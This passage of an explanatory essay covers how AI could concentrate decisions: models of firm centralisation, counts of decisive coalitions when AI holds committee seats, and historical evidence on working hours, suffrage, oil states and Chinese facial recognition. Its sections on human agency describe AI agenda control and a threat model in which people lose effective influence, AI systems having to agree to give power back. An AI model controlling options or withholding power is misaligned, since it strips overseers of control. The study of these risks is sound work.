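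If one unit in the model is worth £320,000, the shop takes in £80,000. Each side receives £40,000 and puts in effort that costs it £10,000, leaving each with a surplus of £30,000. Then technology lets the wholesaler learn everything the retailer knows about local demand. The wholesaler no longer has to bargain with her and can hire her for just enough to cover her effort.

Both now work twice as hard, and revenue doubles to £160,000. The retailer still receives £40,000, but her effort now costs her £40,000 too, so her surplus is zero. The wholesaler's surplus rises to £80,000. Total surplus has risen from £60,000 to £80,000, so the shop is more efficient, but the retailer no longer gains anything from the partnership.

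In principle, the wholesaler could pay her £35,000 for her knowledge, and both would be better off than before. But she can charge for it only if the wholesaler cannot get it without her, and an AI system might learn it from sales records the wholesaler already has. Brynjolfsson and Benzell also note that individuals have little bargaining power over data when one person's data can replace another's. If the café chain could train its AI on any ten of its managers, the eleventh could not charge much for her help. All eleven could bargain together, and Brynjolfsson and Benzell suggest that governments could help people do so.

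In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, by contrast, the parties choose the ownership arrangement together before anyone starts work. They have a reason to choose the arrangement that produces the most in total, because they can compensate anyone who loses. A headquarters that can impose central ownership without compensating anyone may do so even where local ownership would produce more.

### The evidence from shops

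Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence comes from American retailers. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock and how much of it.

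The four largest retailers' share of American retail sales has also grown, from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% now. Brynjolfsson and Benzell give the example of Independence, Iowa, where Walmart sold $10 million of goods in 1985, its first full year there, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. A dozen local businesses closed over the next four years.

These cases involve older information technology. The Mrs. Fields system ran on forecasts of customer traffic, and Walmart's satellites carried sales figures. Neither company had AI that could learn unwritten know-how by watching people work, which is the most important change in the model. The cases do show that managers at headquarters may take decisions away from shops when information becomes cheaper to collect.

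Market share is also a poor measure of who makes decisions, because a national chain can let its managers choose their own stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that traces most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to chains opening in new areas, and chains might have expanded for many reasons. Whether firms centralise their decisions after adopting AI is a question Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future research. Their closest example of AI making the decisions is a small, unprofitable online shop that Anthropic let a language model run.

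### Limits to what headquarters can learn

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several advantages that people may keep over AI. People fold laundry and button shirts more reliably than machines, and they often read faces and voices better. They do better in rare situations with little data, such as unusual medical cases. They can also learn from few examples, as when a toddler recognises elephants after seeing a couple of pictures. And AI may struggle to predict what someone with unusual tastes wants.

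Some of the evidence for this list is too old to settle what AI could do in 2026. The research Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite on learning from a few examples dates from 2006 and 2015, and the comment that radiologists know rare cases is from 2019. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Daron Acemoglu still thinks current models "can't read a room" and fail where human judgement is most valuable, though this is an economist's opinion rather than a measured comparison. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the human advantages to shrink to rarer cases.

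People could also remain better than machines at noticing things and still lose the decision. A waiter may be better than any machine at noticing that a customer is upset, but if he can type "table four is upset" into a tablet, headquarters can decide whether to offer a free dessert. He keeps the decision only if he can't describe what he notices, or if the customer would leave before an answer came.

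What people want may be the hardest thing for headquarters to learn. An AI system might predict from the accounts clerk's past purchases that she would enjoy restoring a boat. But if she is still making up her mind, nobody, including her, can yet know what she will choose.

Other critics defend Hayek's view more directly. The blogger DBx (2026) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", not because planners lack intelligence. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) summarises Cass Sunstein's argument that AI is unlikely to predict complex systems accurately because their parts keep influencing one another. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* notes that Soviet planners in the 1960s also hoped computers would solve their problems, and argues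 that even a superintelligent planner would need prices.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI could run a whole economy from one office, but they don't show that a café manager will keep control of her kitchen. Her chain can buy flour at the market price, respond when it changes, and still decide everything that happens in her kitchen. An economy could keep its markets while the firms in it left almost no decisions to the people on the spot. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, accepts that AI could in theory make planning work, but warns that even benign centralisation has economic and political downsides.

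One economic cost is that people may stop producing the knowledge that AI draws on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who make less effort to learn when AI gives them good advice. If their effort falls enough as the advice improves, and the advice passes a certain level of accuracy, the general knowledge they share eventually disappears, even though each still receives high-quality personal advice. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off. In the depot, drivers who followed an AI system's routes for ten years might no longer know the streets well enough to notice a wrong route.

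Physical distance will also keep some decisions local, because a signal takes minutes to reach Mars even at the speed of light. But AI can make those decisions there. A rover that steers itself decentralizes decisions without giving people any more say.

### Goldfarb's reply

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that AI could centralise decisions in this way but argues that it could also decentralise them, because headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, where local owners pay to use a company's brand and methods, headquarters knows about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a manual. If AI made headquarters' knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand, manage stock and analyse customers without belonging to a chain.

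He also expects AI to give one person the abilities of a whole department. He cites as early evidence an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. Small businesses could still coordinate through online platforms. Millions of sellers already get payment, delivery and analysis tools from Shopify or Amazon's marketplace while deciding for themselves what to sell.

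Finally, Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly and widely. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. He says Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why more powerful AI would spread less widely, though he adds that its spread depends on regulation and on several companies continuing to offer competing models. He doesn't assume that decentralisation would be good, since AI in many hands could also make cyberattacks and misinformation easier.

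Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, and that this could make local ownership workable where it was not before. But they argue that central ownership will still be more attractive where coordination matters a great deal and local managers can achieve little alone. In workshop slides with the same title, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) answer "Maybe" to the idea that AI might strengthen local decision-makers as much as the centre, citing evidence that single AI agents can outperform complicated groups of agents. Those results come from software agents working on set tasks, so they are weak evidence about whether a café owner with good AI needs a head office.

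Both sides' claims fit the same formula. Goldfarb in effect expects AI to raise *α*, because managers could do more alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect it to raise *K* and make a high *λ* easier to exploit. For eleven cafés that headquarters can fully process, raising *α* from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 lifts the threshold only from 1.6 to 2.2. The model puts no maximum on *λ*, so a large enough coordination gain always favours the centre. It also cannot represent a manager who would do better without headquarters, because that would require an *α* above 1.

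Goldfarb's argument has a weakness too, because people can receive knowledge without receiving authority. The Mrs. Fields system brought expert baking decisions to every shop but left the managers with less to decide. A franchisee gains independence only if she can act on the AI's advice, and her contract may forbid her to change supplier or leave the chain. Wide access to AI may not make up for unequal data either. If an independent café owner and a chain of eleven cafés use the same AI system, the chain can still draw on data from eleven times as many customers. Laws that let people take their data elsewhere, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention, would narrow that gap.

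The size of companies cannot settle the dispute over centralisation. Sam Altman has predicted billion-dollar companies with only one person in them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this as a way AI could extend centralisation, and Goldfarb replies that it could equally be radical decentralisation. Sales figures are also ambiguous. If half a town's shopping moved to one platform, thousands of sellers might be setting their own prices on it, or the platform might be hiding any seller who ignored its recommended price.

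A better test would follow franchise chains as headquarters and local owners adopt equally capable AI. Researchers would record who set prices, stock and working hours before and after adoption, whether local owners could overrule the system, and what happened when contracts came up for renewal. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, headquarters should take over more of these decisions, especially in chains whose sites depend heavily on one another. If Goldfarb is right, more owners should gain control of these decisions, or leave the chain and stay in business. Chains that had not yet adopted AI would show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

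### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux's model is a way to record such changes in councils and boards as well as firms. It uses *social choice theory*, the mathematics of how groups turn individual choices into a collective one. A coalition is *decisive* if its agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people.

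If the town had kept a five-member planning committee that decided by majority vote, any three members could carry a decision, so there would be ten minimal coalitions. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
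| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AI systems hold two of the five seats, the three people still have a majority, but only one of the ten minimal coalitions is all human. If both AI systems vote against keeping the footbridge, the people can keep it only if all three agree. The first AI seat causes the largest loss of all-human coalitions, cutting them from ten to four.

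Moon and Boudreaux call this *AI enfranchisement*, because AI systems gain decision-making power. It is one of three ways they think AI can reduce human agency. In another, *human disenfranchisement*, people leave the process. If the committee automated part of its work and cut its seats from five to three, any two members could carry a decision, and there would be three minimal coalitions. All three would consist only of humans, so the town would notice the loss only by checking the coalitions' number and size.

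Under *agenda control*, an AI system chooses which options people see. Five human members might vote freely on three versions of the plan, all of which close the footbridge. Someone who counted coalitions using only those three versions would still find ten made up entirely of humans. To detect the members' loss of control, they would have to count who could have added a fourth version to the list.

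Boudreaux suggests other signs in the RAND interview, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task one AI system handles. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If a committee accepts 99 recommendations out of 100, the AI may be excellent or the members may have stopped reading them. The committee could test this by including a few deliberately bad recommendations and seeing whether anyone objects.

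Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The town would reach it if one AI system, or one human dictator, settled the buses, the budget and the bridge. A committee of five that had to agree unanimously would also be in this state, because its only minimal coalition is all five members, even though each could veto anything. The end state is therefore alarming only when the coalition is small or leaves people out, so it has to be interpreted together with the other measures.

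The café chain shows how the two models connect. If headquarters buys all eleven cafés from the managers who own them, one owner becomes decisive over all the cafés, where each manager had been decisive over one. Within the chain, this has the same form as Moon and Boudreaux's end state, even if the owner is a person who has never used AI. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's account, AI plays its part earlier, by making central ownership profitable.

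### What a count of coalitions leaves out

To count coalitions, a researcher has to know who takes part in a decision and what rule they follow. This is easy for a committee that votes, but harder for a market or a culture, where millions of people affect the outcome without a formal vote. The result also depends on the rule. If the committee of five needed four votes to pass a decision and AI systems held two seats, the three humans could not pass one by themselves, but any two of them could block one.

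A plain count also treats the members as independent, but two copies of the same AI system would probably vote together. If the three people voted as if by coin toss, the AI systems' choice would win seven times out of eight, because it would lose only when all three people opposed it. Two human members who often disagreed would not have that advantage. A count of humans also doesn't distinguish between them, so three directors of the planning company would score as well as three elected councillors.

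The most serious omission is whether anyone carries out the decision. The town's elected council had only human members when it voted to keep the footbridge, so a count would have given it a perfect score. But the vote had no effect, because of the contract and because nobody could redraw the plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a permanent form of this situation, in which people keep formal authority but have lost effective influence. The paper also distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they lose it permanently. A council that hands over its plan for a year has little influence over the plan that year, but may run little risk of losing that influence permanently.

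Moon and Boudreaux's end state concerns the first of these quantities. Its mathematical form does not show that a town could never leave it, so they need other reasons to think it could become irreversible. Boudreaux gives some in the RAND interview: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be costly and complicated. The strength of these reasons depends on the town, including whether it still employs planners and what its contract allows.

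Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations also check whether they could restore human decision-making. They want minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and tests of how new AI systems affect who decides. RAND is developing "agency audits" for this purpose. The town could run a simple version by asking its planners, once a year, to move one bus route and reopen the footbridge without using the AI system. The council would then learn, before the next disputed vote, whether the planners could still do this and whether the company could refuse to carry out their plan.

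## Historical evidence: working hours, and states that need their citizens less

Nobody can test in advance what a whole society would do with people it no longer needed, the way a council can check each year whether its planners could still redraw the plan. The closest historical evidence comes from records of working hours since the Industrial Revolution and from states that have relied mainly on oil revenue.

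### From tasks to clocks

Before factories, many English workers organised their days around tasks. A weaver worked late when cloth was due and took it easy after delivering it. The historian E. P. Thompson, in *Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism* (1967), describes how employers replaced this rhythm with work by the clock, and how people came to see time as something they spent, like money.

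E. P. Thompson quotes a story about an old wheelwright who was paid by the week. When a passer-by wished that God would speed his work, the old man replied that he didn't care whether God did or not, because it was day-work. Someone who sells hours gains nothing by finishing early, so the employer has to find ways to make him hurry. Thompson says employers used supervisors, fines, bells, clocks and wage incentives. Preachers and schools taught the same discipline to people outside the factory.

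Workers resisted, but over time they came to fight on their employers' terms. In E. P. Thompson's account, the first generation of factory workers learned from their masters that time mattered, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. Birth (2022) objects in *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time* that this history is incomplete, partly because Thompson misunderstood how pre-industrial societies thought about time.

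The first wave of machines does not seem to have shortened the working year. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth reconstructed working time from London court witnesses' accounts of what they had been doing at particular hours, and found that Londoners worked longer in 1800 than in 1760. Good international figures begin in 1870, so trends measured from that date start from an unusually high level.

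### Hours since 1870

*The times they are not changin'* (Huberman and Minns, 2007) compiles working hours for eleven European countries, Australia, Canada and the United States. The table shows annual hours per worker for four of these countries. The last column divides the figure for 2000 by 52 to give average weekly hours.

| Country | 1870 | 1900 | 1929 | 1973 | 2000 | Weekly average, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
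| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 1,919 | 1,653 | 32 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 3,056 | 2,128 | 1,808 | 1,463 | 28 |
| Netherlands | 3,274 | 3,037 | 2,233 | 1,709 | 1,352 | 26 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,938 | 2,316 | 1,942 | 1,878 | 36 |

The figures up to 1929 cover full-time production workers, while the later ones cover everyone with a job. Part-time work therefore accounts for some of the later fall, especially in the Netherlands.

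Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work fifteen hours a week within a hundred years, which is at most 780 hours a year. By 2000, seventy years later, British workers' annual hours had fallen about 41% of the way from their 1929 level to 780, Dutch workers' 61% and American workers' 29%. His income forecast has been much more accurate, as average incomes in Britain and the United States have risen into the range he predicted.

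Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours worked have fallen steadily across countries by a little under 0.5% a year, though the post-war United States is an exception. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculate that hours roughly halve over 150 years at this rate. If hours fell by 0.5% a year, British workers would not go from 1,653 hours a year to 780 until around 2150.

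Hours per worker also leave out how many people in a household work. A British household with one earner in 1929 and two in 2000 would have worked 2,257 paid hours in the first year and 3,306 in the second. Some of the extra paid hours replaced unpaid housework, so the household may not have worked more in total, but employers scheduled more of its time.

Our World in Data notes that eight hours a day, five days a week was already typical by 1940, and that most later reductions in working time came as holidays, leave and earlier retirement. Even so, Huberman and Minns cite an estimate that Americans starting work in 1880 could expect to spend 40.1 years in the labour force, and those starting in 1995 could expect 40.3. People now live longer, so they still get more years after work, mostly at the end of their lives.

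These figures don't measure how closely employers control the remaining hours. A warehouse worker on a 38-hour week may have less freedom within each hour than the wheelwright had in his much longer week. Counting hours also can't answer a question E. P. Thompson asked with automation already in mind: what would people who had lived by the clock be able to experience in time that nobody directed?

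### Why people took so much of the gain as income

When hourly pay rises, people can afford more free time, but each free hour also costs them more in lost wages. Boppart and Krusell explain the long decline in working hours by assuming that the first effect is slightly stronger than the second. Keynes implicitly expected it to be much stronger.

Wage records from 1870 to 1900 suggest how far off he was. In the workplaces that Huberman and Minns studied, hourly pay that was 10% higher went with a working week only 1.2% shorter. Suppose a British worker started from the 47-hour week of 1929 and responded to pay in the same way. If her hourly pay were multiplied by *m*, her weekly hours would be

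47 × *m*^(−0.12).

If her pay rose eightfold, the top of Keynes's range for living standards, she would work about 37 hours a week. For her to work only fifteen, the exponent would have to be about −0.55. Huberman and Minns warn that their estimate does not isolate the effect of a pay rise, but the studies they cite for the years after 1950 find even weaker responses.

One explanation for this choice is that people kept finding new things to want. After the Second World War, American unions largely stopped pressing for shorter hours, which Huberman and Minns connect with workers' eagerness to buy consumer goods. But European workers also bought cars and televisions, and their hours kept falling.

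Status competition is another possible explanation. If people work to keep up with those above them, they should work longer where pay is more unequal. Huberman and Minns could test this only roughly, using the gap between the highest and lowest wages in each occupation. Wider gaps went with longer hours in Canada and the United States, but with shorter hours in Belgium, Denmark, Britain and Italy. There was no clear relation in five other European countries. The North American pattern could also arise because a wide pay gap gives ambitious workers more to gain from working longer. Status may well matter, but it is hard to conclude from this evidence that it is the main cause.

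### What unions and laws added

The timing of the decline suggests that bargaining and politics drove it. The average working week in the eleven European countries fell by eight hours between 1870 and 1913, from 65.9 to 57.9, and by another ten hours by 1929. Productivity did not rise sharply in those last sixteen years, many of which Europe spent fighting or recovering from a war. But workers came out of the war with more political power, many governments set legal limits on hours, and the new International Labour Organization (ILO) urged countries in 1919 to adopt a standard working day.

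Part of that drop may come from a change in the sources, since the later figures draw more heavily on manufacturing. Laws were also not the only cause of the drop. Britain and the United States never ratified the ILO's eight-hour resolution, yet their working weeks fell by nine and ten hours over the same period.

Paid holidays are a clearer case. Between the wars, unions and the ILO pushed European governments and employers to pay workers for their days off. Some American employers had introduced paid holidays in the 1920s to win workers away from unions, but appear to have dropped them in the 1930s. By 2000, German workers had 42.5 days off a year and Americans 20. Huberman and Minns attribute almost half of the difference in annual hours between the two countries to those extra days.

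They also looked at whether hours fell where more people voted. In Europe, turnout had no relation to hours over 1870–1900 as a whole. In the 1890s, when several countries extended the vote to more people, turnout 20 percentage points higher was associated with a work week about 2% shorter, or roughly an hour. The estimate shrinks by more than a third without Belgium, where the share of men who could vote jumped from 8% to 90%. In the New World, higher turnout was associated with longer hours, perhaps because many voters there were farmers or employers.

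In *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, Henning (2019) argues that Huberman and Minns still give government too little credit outside Europe, and uses New Zealand's history to challenge their method and conclusions. Their own account of Australia partly supports him, since Melbourne's stonemasons won an eight-hour day in 1856 and Australian hours were unusually short for decades afterwards.

The same records weaken the fear that competition must keep everybody at work. Goods, money and people moved freely before 1913, yet Huberman (2004), in *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, found no race to the bottom in working time. Countries kept different routines because they had different legal, labour and political histories. A firm that closes at noon may lose its customers to a rival, but a country that works fewer hours can usually keep trading, though it earns less. This is less reassuring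 for states preparing for war, which may care more about total output than about their citizens' free time.

Productivity therefore made shorter hours possible, but it didn't determine who got them. Between 1973 and 2000, annual hours fell by 19% in Germany and 3% in the United States, although both countries grew richer. Workers also gained the most when employers had trouble doing without them. The American steel industry adopted a shorter week only in the 1920s, under political pressure and after the supply of immigrant workers had dried up. If AI systems could have filled those jobs, the mills would have had one less reason to shorten the week.

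### Taxes, soldiers and the vote

Belgian workers were too weak to win much from their employers directly, so they turned to politics. In April 1893 they held a general strike for the right to vote. Because the economy needed their work, parliament gave in within days, though it granted richer and better-educated men extra votes. Workers later used their votes to win laws limiting working time. The working week fell by 2.3 hours in the 1890s, no faster than before, and then from 64.2 hours in 1900 to 59.5 in 1913.

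The sociologist Charles Tilly made a broader argument of this kind in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Rulers needed money and soldiers to win wars. Their subjects could supply both but were reluctant to. Rulers could use force, but force was expensive and provoked revolts, so they also bargained. Over several centuries, Tilly argued, people traded taxes and military service for courts, parliaments, pensions and eventually citizenship.

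His own cases show that rulers did not always have to bargain with ordinary people. The Russian state needed peasants as farmers and soldiers, and it got them by giving landlords power over serfs, who could withhold very little. Dutch rulers had to bargain with merchants, who could move their money elsewhere. People gained influence when they could withhold something the state needed.

Researchers have since tested parts of this argument with historical data. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) tracks the size of great powers' armies from 1600 to 2000. It finds that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that long-range precision weapons later made them less useful. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines when governments began to tax large inheritances heavily. It finds strong evidence that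 mass mobilisation for war led to higher taxes on the rich, and little evidence that extending the vote did.

The United States ended conscription in 1973, and France and Germany stopped calling people up later, but none of them took away the vote. This suggests that people's influence doesn't depend only on military need. However, a defender of Tilly could correctly answer that these states still needed taxpayers and workers, so the end of conscription shows only what happens when citizens lose one source of leverage.

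Military need also does not explain who got the vote and when. Britain gave many women the vote in 1918, after they had worked in wartime factories. French women did similar work but did not get the vote until 1944, while women in New Zealand had won it in 1893 without a mass war.

Other researchers think elites shared power because they feared revolt. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) studied the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which English farm labourers broke threshing machines and burned haystacks. The few men who already had the vote were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform where riots had broken out nearby. *Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski, 2009) compared extensions of the vote around the world and concluded that poorer men mostly gained it when rulers feared unrest, and women mostly when parties expected to win their votes.

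Lizzeri and Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) explains the extension of the vote without relying on a threat. If politicians can win by doing favours for a handful of voters, they neglect services that benefit everyone, such as sewers. A majority of existing voters may then prefer a larger electorate, because politicians who need many votes must provide those services. Engerman and Sokoloff, who studied voting rights in the Americas, add that newly settled places short of labour offered the vote to attract people.

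These findings conflict on whether people must be useful to have influence. Settlers who could choose between territories were useful. The Swing rioters were protesting against machines that had taken their winter work and made employers need them less, yet they frightened voters into supporting reform. But the 1832 reform gave the vote to better-off men and not to the labourers, and the courts transported hundreds of the rioters to Australia. People with little economic leverage could still create a crisis, but they had little control over how others resolved it.

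### Does oil keep rulers in power?

Tilly noticed that some newer states had escaped this bargaining. They sold raw materials or received foreign aid, bought weapons abroad, and built armies without asking their own people for much. Oil states are the clearest example, and Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is named after the "resource curse" that such countries are supposed to suffer. The ruler of a *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income from resources, can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and contracts, so citizens have less reason to demand a say and less tax to withhold.

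In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that states more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and region. He found some support for three mechanisms: governments bought off opposition, they spent more on security forces, and oil wealth did less than other wealth to move people into the kinds of education and work that tend to support democracy.

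Comparing countries in this way can mislead. Saudi Arabia has oil and a powerful monarchy, while Belgium has no oil and an elected government. But the Saudi monarchy is older than the Saudi oil industry, so oil cannot have created it. Bad government may also cause reliance on oil, if a dictator scares away every business except oil extraction, which has to be where the oil is.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. This method, called *fixed effects*, removes the influence of anything about a country that never changes, such as its location. If oil blocks democracy, a country should become less democratic, or at least stop democratising, as its oil income grows. Haber and Menaldo found no such tendency. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually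 and judged that resources had helped or made no difference in 45 of them, leaving eight that might be "cursed".

Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They used the same data and argued that the long period had hidden the effect. No country produced much oil before 1918, and even in 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to give them better terms, and the money began to reach rulers directly.

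If that change mattered, oil should have affected democratization only afterwards, and it did. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the others were five times as likely to become democratic. The effect remained when they compared each country with itself over time.

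They also object that the count of 53 countries includes no comparison with countries without oil. Many oil states did become slightly more democratic, but countries without oil became much more so over the same years.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger case for the years since 1980, though it rests on a fairly small group of countries. Eleven states were already significant oil producers in 1960 and remained so, and six of them lie around the Persian Gulf. Fixed effects control for the region's permanent features, but not for something that began to matter there around 1980, such as an outside power's decision to protect its rulers. The finding also concerns whether autocracies become democracies, so it doesn't show that oil money turns a democracy into an autocracy.

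Their explanation raises a problem for plans to tax AI. They argue that the same oil did little political harm while foreign companies kept the profits, but began to protect rulers once governments received the money. A government that replaced taxes on wages with taxes on AI companies would move towards the second situation. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid that, but would also leave them with the power that money brings.

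### Norway and Kuwait

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969, more than half a century after all adults had gained the vote. It already had competing parties, strong unions and an established civil service. Parliament set up a fund for the oil money in 1990, and since 2001 governments have followed a guideline that limits spending from it, on average, to its expected return. Norwegians still pay substantial taxes on their wages. The state could have relied much more on oil money, but voters and politicians decided in advance to limit how much of it the state could spend.

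Before Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, its ruling family relied on merchants for customs revenue and loans, and the merchants expected a say in return. In 1938 they pushed the ruler into accepting an elected council, which he dissolved within months. In *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), Jill Crystal argues that oil ended the ruler's need for the merchants' money, and that they largely gave up their political claims in exchange for a share of the new wealth.

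Kuwait's earlier politics left it with an elected assembly, created by the 1962 constitution, that was unusually strong for the Gulf because it could question ministers and force them out. But the emir suspended the assembly in 1976, 1986 and 2024. Kuwaitis pay no personal income tax, so they could not respond by withholding it.

The contrast suggests that the institutions people have before the money arrives matter a great deal. But Norway has never stopped needing its people. They run its hospitals, schools and oil platforms, and a general strike would still bring the country to a halt. Its case shows that voters can restrain a government with a second source of income while they still have leverage, but not that good institutions would be enough without that leverage.

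Kuwait's economy also depends on human work, but foreigners do most of it. They make up most of the residents but cannot vote, and a worker who causes trouble can lose both the job and the right to stay. Kuwait needs foreign workers as a group but can replace almost any one of them. Their position is much like that of the town's drivers if the company could hire new ones overnight.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

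Oil money can pay for police, but a ruler still needs people willing to do the work. AI might reduce that need as well. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities prevent unrest. It matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with government purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies. Most of its comparisons are between prefectures, the local areas below provinces, over three-month periods.

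Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy more of the technology. A rise of one standard deviation in local unrest was followed by a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in purchases over the next three months. But areas with more unrest may differ in other ways, so they also used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, and it has no obvious connection with police budgets. Using only the differences in unrest that weather could predict, they estimated a rise of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

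Next they tested whether the technology reduces unrest. They compared how much good protest weather raised unrest in places with more and less facial recognition. Comparing unrest alone would have been misleading, because the police buy the technology where they expect trouble. With an average amount of facial recognition, a one standard deviation increase in good protest weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more facial recognition, the rise was 0.69, about a quarter less. The effect of the weather fell by about half where the police had bought both more cameras and more facial recognition, but cameras alone made no difference.

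Beraja and colleagues checked other explanations. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and banks did not weaken the effect of the weather, so the result does not seem to come simply from local governments being modern or well run. Past unrest did not weaken the effect either.

A year after police departments bought the technology, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This smaller finding may matter more for human leverage, because a patrol officer can choose to ignore a neighbour who joins a march. A department with fewer patrols depends less on that officer's cooperation, though it still needs people to read the screens and make arrests.

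Police purchases also helped to improve the technology. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced nearly 49% more software within two years, including software for shops and other private customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases strengthen AI companies.

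The results have several weak points. Unlike the weather, the amount of facial recognition in a place is under people's control, and police forces that buy more of it may also do other things that discourage protest. Weather alone predicts local unrest poorly, so the method works only when weather is combined with whether unrest broke out elsewhere that day. One step also randomly splits the data, and when Beraja and colleagues repeated it with a hundred different splits, the median estimate for purchases was 0.24, well below their main figure. In the simplest version of the second test, the evidence that facial recognition weakens the effect of weather is only marginally significant.

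News reports are also an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors its press, although protests, demands and threats all gave similar results. Unrest could also fall without citizens losing influence, for example if officials had dealt with their complaints, though facial recognition seems unlikely to bring that about. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their data cover facial recognition, and end before AI systems could do much of an official's work.

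### The people every state has needed

Iran in 1978 was about as close to a pure rentier state as a large country gets. The Shah had oil money, a big army and a feared secret police. That autumn, oil workers went on strike and exports collapsed. The following February, the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the regime fell within hours. Oil had freed the Shah from needing most Iranians' taxes, but he still needed workers to pump the oil and soldiers willing to use force for him.

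In every other case, too, those in power still needed human workers. Employers who conceded shorter hours needed workers for the remaining hours, and the Chinese police still employ officers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that because of this dependence, even the cruellest past societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state whose AI systems could run the oil field, guard the palace and keep the accounts would not depend on people in this way, so it might have to concede even less to its citizens than oil states do.

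They could also overstate it. An oil field stays where it is and a ruler can seize it with a few soldiers, whereas an AI company's computers, engineers and customers may be spread over several countries. The income might then go to foreign companies, as most oil profits once did, and a local ruler would gain less from it. Unlike oil, AI could also help citizens organise. Historians can show that when a new source of wealth arrived, people with votes and unions did better than people without them. But those voters and union members lived in economies that would have stopped without them, and no historical comparison can separate how much their institutions protected them from how much their work did.

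## Experiments on individuals: working with AI, keeping skills and receiving cash

Researchers can give AI tools or cash to a small, randomly chosen group of people and compare them with a group that doesn't receive them, which historians cannot do with a country's oil money. These experiments help to show whether people add anything to what an AI system can do alone, whether people who have worked with AI can still manage without it, and what people do with their time when they depend less on wages.

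### Whether people add anything to AI

An office that gives its clerks an AI system usually compares their work with what they did before. This shows whether the AI helps the clerks, but not whether they improve on what the AI would do alone.

In one experiment, people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they could see an AI system's prediction. The system alone was right 73% of the time, so using it without people was the most accurate method. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% of the time when they could see the AI's predictions, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

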